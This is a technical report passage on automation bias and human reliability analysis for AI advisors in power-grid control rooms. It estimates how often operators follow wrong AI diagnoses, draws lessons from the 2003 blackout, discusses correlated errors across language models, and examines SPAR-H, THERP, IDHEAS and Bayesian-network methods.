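Showing operators how confident an AI model is could help them decide when to check its advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to test this idea with ChatGPT-5.1. According to the trial's listing on DecenTrialz, the intervention tells physicians how accurate the model generally is and adds a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Such signals can help only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. A confident mistake would get a reassuring colour and might become harder to catch. In Bartlett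 and McCarley's dot-judging experiments, ratings of the aid's evidence did not measurably improve people's decisions.

Explanations do not reliably protect people from wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, states that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. The skipped interventions in the life-support plant fit this pattern. Making the decisive measurement easy to reach may therefore help operators more than a longer explanation.

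Forced checking slows operators down and does not guarantee that they pay attention. Chanda and colleagues required physicians to commit to their own answer and then assess the sources, yet when the advice was wrong, the physicians still abandoned 35% of their initially correct answers. In the life-support plant, requiring operators to open every reading would not have helped those who looked at a reading without taking it in. Asking them to enter the value might help, though none of these experiments tested that.

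A compulsory pause may lead operators to check more. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which the most automated aid waited for a fixed time before acting, so that the operator could veto the action. Participants with this aid spent more time checking than those who had to carry out the actions themselves. They could not save time by confirming quickly, but they also had no repair to perform, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the pause. In a simulation, a compulsory pause should both lower the follow rate and lengthen the delay.

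Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, so a second operator is not a complete safeguard against wrong advice. A model should therefore not square the follow rate to get the probability that two people in one room both follow the same advice.

### Follow rates for a simulation

The table applies the measured rates to the earlier event-tree example, in which the advisor is wrong in 5% of events. Without an advisor, one room failed in 19.7% of events and all three rooms failed together in 0.77%.

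| Situation | Follow rate | One room fails | Three rooms fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an earlier wrong diagnosis | 5% | 3.3% | 0.06% |
| First wrong diagnosis, second experiment by Manzey and colleagues | 20% | 3.9% | 0.24% |
| First wrong diagnosis, first experiment by Manzey and colleagues | 43% | 4.8% | 0.79% |
| Wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues | 74% | 6.1% | 2.5% |

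The advisor is worth having for a single room at every measured follow rate. When three rooms share an advisor, the experiments give conflicting results on whether it makes joint failure rarer or more common.

A modeller could reasonably assume that operators follow the first wrong diagnosis they receive about 40% of the time, with further runs at 20% and 75%. A rate of 5% is defensible only if operators have recently seen the same advisor give a wrong diagnosis and know that it was wrong. When the advisor fails to raise an alarm, the corresponding rates are 80% the first time and about 20% afterwards, but these come from so few participants that they are little more than placeholders.

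The follow rate should also depend on how often the advisor fails. If a control room handles one fault a week and the advisor misdiagnoses 5% of them, the operators will see two or three wrong diagnoses a year and may soon become more careful. If the advisor is wrong only once in a thousand faults, most operators would see their first wrong diagnosis after years of good advice, a situation that no two-hour session can reproduce. A modeller who tests a more reliable advisor but keeps the follow rate fixed may therefore overestimate the improvement.

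Results from students may overstate or understate how often licensed operators would follow wrong advice. Operators know their plant better, and the results from radiologists suggest that experience offers some protection. But operators also work night shifts, face real consequences and may have used the advisor for years. None of these experiments gave a wrong diagnosis to licensed control-room staff, so any correction for expertise relies on judgement.

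Most of the Berlin participants faced only one or two wrong diagnoses, so a result of 43% could mean either that every operator has a 43% chance of following a wrong diagnosis, or that 43% of operators almost always follow one and the rest almost never do. In the second case, an agent-based model would need a separate follow rate for each operator, and a control room's risk would depend on who is on shift.

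Each experiment also used only a few wrong diagnoses, and some are probably more convincing than others. This variation matters when several rooms receive the same diagnosis. Suppose that operators follow half of an advisor's wrong diagnoses 20% of the time and the other half 74% of the time. In the event-tree example, all three rooms fail together in 1.35% of events. A simulation that used the average follow rate of 47% for every event would give only 0.96%. The simulation should instead draw the follow rate once for each event and apply it to every room that receives the advice.

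## Evidence from working control rooms and deployed assistants

On 14 August 2003, control-room staff in the American Midwest relied on two tools that had stopped working without their knowledge, and a run of line failures in Ohio grew into a blackout across the north-eastern United States and part of Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation, reconstructs the afternoon from phone transcripts, computer logs and interviews. One tool was an alarm system, and the other was a *state estimator*, a program that estimates voltages and flows throughout the grid by fitting incomplete measurements to a mathematical model. Neither was an AI advisor, but the operators were in the same position as participants in the laboratory studies of omission errors, because software they depended on gave no warning while faults developed.

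### Two control rooms without warning

FirstEnergy, a utility, ran the grid in northern Ohio. MISO, its regional coordinator, monitored that grid and its neighbours from a separate control room and was responsible for warning of dangers that a single utility might miss.

At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a result with an unacceptable error because its model still showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst corrected this and had good results by 13:07. While looking for the problem, he had switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes, and he went to lunch without switching it back on. Nobody noticed until about 14:40. By then another line had tripped outside MISO's area, the model again showed it as in service, and the program could not reach a solution. Confirming the cause took until about 15:30, partly because a MISO operator mistakenly told the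 engineer that the line was working. MISO therefore could not test whether the grid would survive the loss of another line for most of the afternoon.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 and had no function to report its own failure. The server running it failed at 14:41, and the backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Both server failures triggered automatic pages to the company's IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem. The alarms were still not working, but the IT staff did not ask the operators whether they had come back.

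| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:27 | A line between FirstEnergy and AEP, a neighbouring utility, trips and reconnects |
| 14:32 | AEP phones about the trip, of which FirstEnergy has no record |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy loses a first major line |
| 15:32 | It loses a second |
| 15:41 | The line that AEP had phoned about trips for good |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that the alarms are not working |
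| 15:46 | Only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand might still prevent the blackout |
| 16:06 | FirstEnergy loses another major line and the uncontrollable cascade begins |

FirstEnergy's operators took the silence to mean nothing had changed. When AEP phoned, the operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant to FirstEnergy's system. Calls from a nuclear plant, MISO and PJM, another regional coordinator, gave further clues. The investigators found that the operators had unknowingly used outdated information to discount what the callers told them. Valid measurements were still arriving in the computer system, and the operators could have checked the displays by hand if they had known they needed to.

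This was an omission error and a joint failure of aid and operator, because the phone calls gave evidence that did not depend on the alarms. About 70 minutes passed between AEP's call and the operator's report to the IT staff. The loss of the first line at 15:05 left the grid unable to withstand some further failures. The rules of the time gave operators at most 30 minutes to make it secure again, but they did not know that the 30 minutes had started, and they missed the deadline.

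In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, most participants who had experienced missed alarms in training noticed the next missed alarm. FirstEnergy's alarm software had also failed before, though in a different way, but the operators did not suspect that it had failed again. Those on shift may not have experienced the earlier failures, so the case does not contradict the experiment, but it gives little reason to assume that control room staff learn from every breakdown.

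The two tools failed for different reasons, so this was not the failure of a shared advisor, but their failures had some connection to the faults. A state estimator fails when the real grid differs from its model, which is more likely once lines have started to trip. The line that caused MISO's program to fail had touched a tree on a hot afternoon with little wind, and so did the three lines that FirstEnergy lost. An advisor's error rate on ordinary days may therefore understate its error rate during the events that start cascades.

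The failures also lasted for some time, and FirstEnergy lost three major lines during a single breakdown of its alarms. If a simulated tool is out of service 1% of the time and the model draws a new random number for each fault, the tool will miss three faults in a row about one time in a million. If one breakdown covers all three faults, the tool will miss them 1% of the time.

MISO received a signal when the first line tripped, but its screens showed this as a change in circuit breaker status, and staff had to look up which line the breakers belonged to. MISO did not discover that the line was out until after the blackout. An AI advisor that matched the breakers to the line could have given FirstEnergy more than half an hour's notice. An advisor that relied on FirstEnergy's alarm list would have given no warning, because the list showed no alarms. One that looked only for overloads would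 also have missed the first line's failure, since the line was carrying 44% of its rated load when it hit the tree.

### Which advisors operators use today

Grid companies' statements are mostly about what AI could do. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of the Texas grid, says machine-learning systems "can assist" its operators with real-time recommendations, but this wording does not establish that its control room has such a system. PJM (2024) reports on its own experiments with AI and expects that realising the technology's potential will take time. It lists five needs a company must meet to deploy AI successfully and keep it going.

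A tool's purpose also matters. People may have hours to find a mistake in a demand forecast or a planning study. A search tool returns a document that the operator can read. Only an advisor used for live diagnosis or for choosing an action directly affects the operator's delay and can lead to a commission error within the time window. GridOptions, the tool mentioned earlier that proposes ways to relieve an overload, is this kind of advisor.

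A dashboard from NLR, a US national laboratory, applies a language model to grid alarms. The model runs on local computers, and the US Department of Energy funded the work. The tool addresses the task that went wrong in Ohio, but funding and a working dashboard do not show that operators use it during real faults.

Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) describes the company's own product for power plants, the Ovation Virtual Advisor. Operators ask it questions in ordinary language, and it answers from manuals, system history and a knowledge base, which is mainly document search. It also diagnoses faults, but the examples are faults in the control system's own computers, such as a controller short of memory, rather than in the boiler or turbine. This kind of diagnosis might have helped FirstEnergy, whose computers had failed, but it would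 not find the cause of an overloaded line.

The clearest report of harm from a deployed assistant comes from the online retailer Amazon. The company has stated that one of several recent outages of its website and app involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This is a commission error outside the laboratory. According to Fortune (2026), the *Financial Times* saw two versions of an internal Amazon document about the outages. The first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and the second did not. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts how many of the incidents began with wrong advice.

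### Reading claims about faster resolution

Emerson, a vendor, claims that asking questions in ordinary language shortens response times in abnormal situations, but the article gives no measured times or figures for the accuracy of the advice. Operators of cloud computing services can measure this effect more easily because they deal with many incidents and their software records when each one opens and closes.

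Even a large set of such records can mislead, because engineers usually decide for themselves when to consult an assistant. Suppose an assistant saves no time, so that routine incidents take 30 minutes and unfamiliar ones take 120 whether or not anyone consults it. Engineers consult it in 80 of 100 routine incidents, where it finds a matching document, but in only 20 of 100 unfamiliar ones. The incidents in which they consult it then average 48 minutes, and the others average 102.

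| | Routine incidents | Unfamiliar incidents | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 80 | 20 | 48 minutes |
| Without it | 20 | 80 | 102 minutes |

The useless assistant appears to cut resolution time by more than half. If engineers instead used it mainly when they were stuck, it would appear to double the time. Comparing the months before and after its introduction avoids this problem, but the company may have changed its software, staff or alarms in the meantime. A fairer test would be to assign the assistant to incidents or shifts at random.

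Timing should also run until the service is stable and somebody has confirmed the cause. An engineer who accepts a wrong diagnosis may close an incident quickly and see it return an hour later. If the records count this as two short incidents, the wrong advice lowers the average resolution time. The company should therefore report how often the first diagnosis was right. Without both measures, a shorter resolution time in the field is weaker evidence than the time savings in the formaldehyde experiment, where researchers chose the faults and timed every participant on them.

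The results may also transfer poorly from cloud services to a power grid. An engineer can often undo a faulty software change and try again, but an operator who redispatches generators for the wrong reason has used up part of the fixed time available to respond.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying advisors from different companies helps only to the extent that the products err on different events. Even when they err on the same event, different wrong diagnoses would at least alert operators who compare them.

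The largest set of measurements comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) made a similar count for 15 models on legal questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with models from Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions.

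| Study | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 87% | – |
| *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 67% (10 of 15) | 31% |
| *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 71% (10 of 14) | 38% |

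The last two rows rest on very few questions, and a third comparison, with Claude Opus 4.7, was not statistically significant. However, both companies' models tended to repeat the shared wrong answers when asked again, so asking an advisor several times would not have exposed these mistakes.

Buying from a different company reduces the overlap in errors by only a few percentage points. On the Hugging Face questions, Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer raised the rate of matching errors by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. More accurate models had more errors in common, even across developers, so a company that buys the two most accurate products may get two that make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although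 neither company had announced any connection.

Part of this agreement may come from errors in the tests' answer keys. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points out that such errors would also make models appear to fail together. If two models both give the correct answer to a wrongly marked question, they count as sharing a mistake, which could explain some of the extra overlap among accurate models.

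That study asked 15 small models to estimate quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for repeated answers from one model, and models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. A standard formula converts such a correlation r into the number of independent answers that n correlated ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

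With r at 0.59, answers from 30 models carry about as much information as 1.65 independent answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result, with five models equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. The 1.6 figure probably overstates the shared errors, because it is based on the spread of the models' votes, and models also vote alike when they are all right.

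Combining several models therefore gains little. In the test of Colombian law, a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but voting did not always select it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting improved results less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently, and no combination beat the best single model. Different models failed together less often than copies of one model, but rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Three control rooms that use one model with differently worded instructions should therefore count as having a shared advisor.

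Using a second model to check the first may also be unreliable. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

Estimates of how much models' errors overlap vary with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, though some of the answers may have been in the training data. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found lower correlations, about 0.38 to 0.65, between whether one model was right and whether another was. It concludes that combining models could make a system more robust.

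*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the same answers can suggest much or little excess agreement, depending on which models and questions a researcher includes and how the baseline treats difficult questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accordingly adjusts for questions on which most models choose the same wrong option. When models fail together, a grid company's control rooms receive wrong advice at the same time whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. A differently trained model may help if the models fail because they learned from the same text, but it may not if the fault itself is misleading.

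### What this means for three control rooms

The event tree can turn these correlations into a rate of joint failure. Suppose that three rooms use different advisors, each wrong in 5% of events, but that some events are harder to diagnose than others. Let p be the chance of wrong advice in a given event, and let the three advisors err independently once p is fixed. With f, u and a as before, the chance that all three rooms fail is

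$$P(\text{all fail}) = \mathrm{E}\Big[\big(p\,[\,f+(1-f)\,u\,]+(1-p)\,a\big)^3\Big]$$

where E denotes the average over events. The table assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a common choice for a probability that varies. The more p varies, the more the advisors' errors are correlated.

| Correlation between the advisors' errors | All three rooms fail |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.017% |
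| 0.38 (lowest pair in *The ORCA Benchmark*) | 0.40% |
| 0.50 | 0.59% |
| 0.65 (highest pair in *The ORCA Benchmark*) | 0.86% |
| 1 (shared advisor) | 1.57% |

Using different products would prevent between 45% and 75% of the triple failures that a shared advisor causes, if the products' errors overlapped as much as those on the calculation problems. Independent advisors would prevent far more. In the base case, three unaided rooms fail together in 0.77% of events. Rooms using different products would fail together less often than this if 75% of the triple failures were prevented, and slightly more often if 45% were.

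None of the tests used grid faults, and a correlation measured on one set of questions may not hold for advisors that err in only 5% of events. A control-room product adds its own data and calculation tools to the language model. These additions could make two products more different, or more alike if both take their data from the same state estimator. A company could test this by replaying past faults to both products and recording which faults each product gets wrong and what answer it gives.

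### What incident records leave out

A public account such as Amazon's shows that wrong advice contributed to an outage, but a modeller also needs to know exactly what the tool recommended, whether it cited the wiki page, and whether the engineer checked the advice or could have. An engineer without the tool might have read the same outdated page and made the same mistake, in which case the tool only passed the error on.

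Investigators of the 2003 blackout could answer comparable questions because FirstEnergy recorded its operators' phone calls. The transcripts show what callers reported and how operators responded, and investigators could check later recollections against them. FirstEnergy indicated that it had discovered the loss of its first line while looking into a call from MISO at 15:36, but investigators found nothing in the logs or transcripts to show that anyone there knew of the loss before the blackout. An operator's exchange with an AI advisor leaves a similar record only if someone decides to keep one.

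Near misses are harder to count because incident records leave them out. Suppose an advisor gives 100 wrong diagnoses and operators follow 20 of them. In 15 of those 20 cases the operator notices the mistake in time, and in the other five the operator causes an outage. The incident records then contain the five commission errors, but not the 15 recoveries or the 80 cases in which operators rejected the advice. The event tree needs both the follow rate (20%) and the recovery rate among those who followed the advice (three-quarters), and nobody can calculate either from these records.

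A usable record would cover every consultation, including those that ended well. It would contain the advice as the operator saw it, the model version, the measurements the operator opened afterwards, the action taken and the cause engineers later confirmed. Software could store most of this automatically. The operator's diagnosis before seeing the advice would be hard to collect during an emergency, so companies may have to gather it in simulator exercises.

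## Human reliability analysis of operators with AI advisors

Incident records rarely show how often operators follow wrong advice. Nuclear engineers have long faced a similar shortage of data on other human errors, because serious ones are too rare to estimate their frequency from records alone. They use *human reliability analysis* to estimate a *human error probability*, the probability that an operator fails at a defined task in defined conditions. The analyst usually starts with a base rate for the type of task and adjusts it for conditions such as time, stress, training and the interface.

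An advisor complicates this approach because it creates two sets of conditions. Correct advice makes the operator's task easier, but wrong advice may make it harder than it would be with no advice.

### A SPAR-H estimate

SPAR-H is a simple method that industry and regulators use widely, and some grid models borrow its values. *SPAR-H*, a page in a personal wiki that cites the method's handbook, gives starting error probabilities of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst multiplies the starting probability by eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. NRC guidance adds an adjustment for dependence on earlier errors and a check against a minimum value.

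Suppose an operator has to diagnose the overloaded line from the earlier example. Without an advisor, the operator has barely adequate time. The advisor makes the time adequate and improves the interface.

| | Without advisor | With advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for a diagnosis | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Available time | × 10 (barely adequate) | × 1 (nominal) |
| Stress | × 2 (high) | × 2 (high) |
| Interface | × 1 (nominal) | × 0.5 (good) |
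| Five other factors | × 1 | × 1 |
| Human error probability | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The advisor appears to prevent 95% of errors because the calculation has no term for wrong advice. If the advisor is wrong in 5% of events and operators follow 40% of its wrong advice, the event tree gives a failure rate of about 3.6%, compared with 1% when wrong advice is left out. The failure rate is about 2.8% if operators follow 20% of the wrong advice, and about 5% if they follow 75%.

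An analyst can include wrong advice by rating the task a second time for the events in which it occurs. SPAR-H has an interface rating for missing or misleading information, which multiplies the error probability by 50. Together with the factors for time and stress, this gives a product S of 1,000, which would turn a base rate of 0.01 into an impossible probability of 10. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction:

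$$P = \frac{N S}{N(S-1)+1}$$

where N is the base rate. The result is 0.91. For an operator who would fail 20% of the time unaided, that corresponds to a follow rate of 89%, higher than in any of the experiments described earlier. The rating describes instruments that mislead, whereas operators usually know that an advisor can be wrong.

The SPAR-H multipliers have a weak basis. Boring and Blackman (2007) wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* because the method's handbook does not clearly explain where they come from. Most go back to THERP, a method published in 1983, so the factor of 0.5 for a good interface is not a measurement of an AI advisor's effect.

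### Where an advisor fits among the factors

In *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) discuss several places where an analyst could account for an AI system. SPAR-H already counts software under the interface factor. An advisor also affects the task's complexity and the training operators need. Petro-HRA, a related method for the oil industry, has a teamwork factor that would suit an AI that people treated as a colleague, although Skogstad and colleagues thought this idea sounded like science fiction.

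The choice of factor can change the result considerably. SPAR-H's lowest multiplier is 0.5 for the interface and 0.1 for complexity, where it applies to an obvious diagnosis. Entering the same advisor under complexity instead of interface would lower the error probability in the example from 0.01 to 0.002. Skogstad and colleagues warn that the existing values were not set with AI in mind, and would prefer new task types and factors.

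They also point out that an estimate can become outdated. An AI system that continues to learn may behave differently a year later, and so may the operators who use it. As their trust grows, operators may react more slowly and take over less often, until they no longer really take part in decisions they formally control. An analyst who visits the control room only in the advisor's first month would miss this change. Advisors could also affect reliability indirectly, through staffing, training and the status of the operator's job.

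Skogstad and colleagues base these concerns on interviews and their own experience of risk analysis, so the paper shows where the methods may fail but not by how much. Bye (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that most modern methods start with the human's role and can therefore still describe an operator who works with AI. The two positions are compatible because an analyst can keep the list of tasks and conditions and still need new numbers for some of them.

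Bye leaves open whether to analyse the human and the AI separately or as one system. He notes that developers may be satisfied with an AI that is right 94% of the time, which is far too unreliable for nuclear process control. If a plant used such an advisor, safety would depend on operators catching nearly all of its errors, and none of SPAR-H's eight factors measures how well they do that.

### Treating the advisor's error as a colleague's error

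THERP has formulas for the probability of a second human error after a first. They start from N, the probability of the second error if the two are independent. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, and the formula for that level raises N.

| Dependence | Formula | N = 0.01 | N = 0.2 | Equivalent follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 5% |
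| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 14% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The last column follows from the algebra. Each formula can be written as

$$P = d + (1-d)\,N$$

where d is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. In a share d of cases, the first error always leads to the second. In the rest, the second person fails as often as usual. The event tree has the same expression for an operator with wrong advice, with the follow rate as d and the unaided failure probability as N.

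There is a good case for applying THERP's formulas to advisor and operator, because an operator who reads a wrong diagnosis is in much the same position as one who hears it from a colleague, and analysts already have software and procedures for such calculations. At high dependence, reducing the base error rate N from 0.01 to 0.001 only lowers the result from 0.505 to 0.5005, so an analyst should spend more effort on the follow rate than on the base rate.

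The values of d are harder to defend. THERP's handbook documents no technical basis for them and recommends revising them as data become available, but analysts still use the original values. None of the values falls between 14% and 50%, but two of the follow rates measured in Berlin do (20% and 43%), so an analyst would have to round them to a level that could be far off.

There is little evidence even on successive human errors. Ulrich, Boring and colleagues (2023) examined records of 27 student interns who dealt with a loss of feedwater several times in a simplified nuclear simulator (*Solutions for Enhanced Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools and Methodologies*). Interns who took an action outside the procedure in the first trial were four times as likely to do so in the second as those who had not, and six times as likely in the third.

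These figures may reflect differences between participants more than dependence. A student who has not understood the procedure will probably make errors in every trial, even if no error causes the next. Ulrich and colleagues also compared individual steps and found no significant link between success on one step and errors on the next. They call their findings preliminary and plan to test the effect by deliberately introducing errors.

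They also note that dependence can be negative, because people who notice an error may learn from it. In the second Berlin experiment, for example, participants who had already seen a wrong diagnosis were less likely to follow a later one. An analyst who used THERP to link an operator's responses to successive wrong diagnoses would raise the probability of the later error, although the experiment suggests lowering it. The formulas are therefore better suited to linking the advisor's error to the operator's error within one event.

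### Common causes in IDHEAS

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, estimates errors separately for detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding, acting and coordinating with other teams. *Human Reliability Analysis*, a page in the same personal wiki, describes the teamwork part as the most natural place for an AI advisor, a judgement based on the method's structure rather than on measurements.

Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, explain how to link two errors in this method. Instead of choosing a general level of dependence, the analyst asks how the first failure changes the conditions for the second task. The analyst looks for five links between the tasks: the same functions or systems, closeness in time, the same personnel, the same location, and the same procedure. In the quick version of the analysis,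 each effect that applies has an impact value dᵢ, and the analyst combines them with the independent probability N:

$$P = 1-(1-N)\prod_i (1-d_i)$$

With a single effect, this expression is the same as in THERP. The impact value is 0.3 if the first failure leaves the crew with a wrong understanding of the situation because the tasks share systems or personnel. It is 0.35 if the tasks share a procedure. If an analyst treated the advisor's wrong diagnosis as the first failure, these values would correspond to follow rates of 30% and 35%. Both rates lie between the 20% and 43% measured in Berlin, but this does not validate the impact values, because Kichline and colleagues adapted them from general factors in IDHEAS-ECA.

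The guidance is more directly useful for estimating recovery. It compares the time available for the second task with the time required:

| Time available divided by time required | Impact value |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 1 |
| 1 to less than 2 | 0.1 |
| 2 to less than 3 | 0.01 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.001 |
| More than 4 | Negligible |

In the overloaded-line example, an operator who follows wrong advice discovers the mistake in minute 12, with eight minutes left. Diagnosing the fault again, choosing an action and carrying it out take 16 minutes, so the ratio of time left to time needed is 0.5 and failure is certain. With a 40-minute window, the ratio would be 1.75 and the impact value only 0.1. A modeller could use this rule to make the chance of recovery depend on the time left, although the values change in coarse steps.

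The guidance fits a shared advisor less well. Two control rooms may work on connected systems at the same time, but they have different staff and locations, and none of the five links covers shared software. Kichline and colleagues also tell analysts not to count conditions that would have existed without the first failure. The second room gets the wrong diagnosis whether or not the first room fails, so by this rule the diagnosis is not a dependency. The analyst has to include it in the conditions for each room separately and give all the rooms wrong advice in the same events, as the event tree does.

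The guidance treats a faulty procedure differently. It sets the probability of a second failure to 1 if both tasks use the same procedure, the procedure's faults make the first failure likely, and there is no chance to recover between the tasks. An analyst who counted the advisor as a shared procedure could conclude that all rooms fail whenever one does. In the event tree's base case, all three rooms would then fail in 5.5% of events instead of 1.57%. That estimate is too pessimistic, because operators can reject advice and some failures are unrelated to it.

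Another rule in the guidance could make the result too optimistic. Under this rule, a relevant success between two failures removes the dependence between them, because it gives the crew a chance to correct its understanding. But if one control room rejects the wrong advice, the others still have it on their screens, and that rejection only helps them if someone tells them about it.

Kichline and colleagues add that, in current practice, analysts do not lower the probability of a later error when an earlier action succeeds. An advisor's benefit comes from this effect, since right advice helps the operator succeed. An analysis that used only dependence rules would therefore count the harm from wrong advice and omit the benefit of right advice, whereas the SPAR-H example counted only the benefit. The guidance may still change, because the NRC asked for public comments on it in November 2025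 (Joshi, 2026, *Comment on Research Information Letter Report*).

### Making the operator's error depend on the advisor's

A Bayesian network, like the one that Amazu and colleagues used, can include both effects by linking causes to their consequences with arrows. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, use one to link successive human errors. If two failures A and B share a cause Z, then

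$$P(B\mid A) = \sum_z P(B\mid Z=z)\,P(Z=z\mid A)$$

The failure of A is evidence about the shared cause, Z, and so changes the estimate for B. Cheng and colleagues apply this to causes such as stress and poor teamwork, but Z can also represent whether a shared advisor is right or wrong.

In the event tree's base case, the advice is wrong in 5% of events and any given room fails in 5.5%. If one room has failed, the probability that the advice was wrong rises to 61%, and the probability that a second room fails rises to 43%. If two have failed, the advice was almost certainly wrong (98%), and the third fails with a probability of 67%. Multiplying 5.5%, 43% and 67% gives the 1.57% probability found earlier that all three rooms fail.

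THERP can come close to this result only if the analyst happens to choose the right level of dependence between the rooms. High dependence gives 1.5%, but moderate dependence gives 0.20% and low dependence 0.06%. The analyst doesn't have to choose a level with the network, because it calculates the dependence between rooms from the advisor's error rate and the operators' responses to its advice.

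Cheng and colleagues distinguish a shared cause from a failure that changes later conditions. After following wrong advice and discovering the mistake, an operator has less time and probably more stress on the next attempt. The network can represent this as an arrow from the first attempt to the conditions for the second.

Their method also treats success as evidence. In their example, a crew opens a relief valve by hand after a nuclear plant has lost power, and success in communicating information lowers the estimated chance of operating the wrong component. However, they set the probability of the observed success to 1, when it is 0.987 by their own figures. They therefore overstate how much that success should change their estimates of stress and teamwork, and the published reduction is too large, although the equations are sound.

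A network can also include a cause that affects both the advisor and the operator, such as a faulty meter. Suppose a meter is faulty in 5% of events. The advisor is wrong in 60% of these events and about 2% of the others, or 5% overall. Operators follow a wrong diagnosis 40% of the time when working meters contradict it and 90% of the time when a faulty meter supports it. Unaided operators fail in 80% of events with a faulty meter and 17% of the others.

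With these invented numbers, wrong advice is followed by failure in 39 of every 1,000 events. A model that used the 40% follow rate throughout, with the average unaided failure rate of 20%, would give only 26. In the Berlin experiments, participants could always refute the wrong diagnosis from the plant's readings. The rates measured there therefore apply to working meters, and a network would need a second, probably higher rate for faulty ones.

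### Separating machine failures from crew failures

In another 2026 conference paper, *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri aim to connect human reliability analysis with AI. They observe that the few existing studies of humans and AI do not analyse machine and crew failures separately in detail. They study the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX.

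They divide the crew's response into five tasks, such as disengaging the autopilot and trimming the aircraft by hand. For each task, they identify ways the crew failed or could have failed, and use Bayesian networks to adjust the probabilities of these failures for factors such as stress. For example, the probability of operating the control column incorrectly rises from 0.00029 to 0.0008 with high stress and reduced attention.

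All these probabilities describe the crew. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave it to future work to define how an AI system can fail and how often, so their paper does not yet provide the separation they call for. The base rates and multipliers come from earlier work by Levine, not from observations of pilots working with AI. Jafarli and Al-Douri conclude that the case demonstrates the method's suitability and robustness, but analysing a single accident afterwards cannot test whether the probabilities are accurate.

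MCAS also differs from an advisor because it moved the aircraft's controls itself and left the pilots to counteract it. The case is more useful for showing how a common cause can affect both an advisor and an operator who rely on the same meter. The faulty sensor fed wrong data to both the software and the captain's display, while the sensor on the other side gave a very different reading. The airline had not bought the optional feature that warned when the two sensors disagreed.

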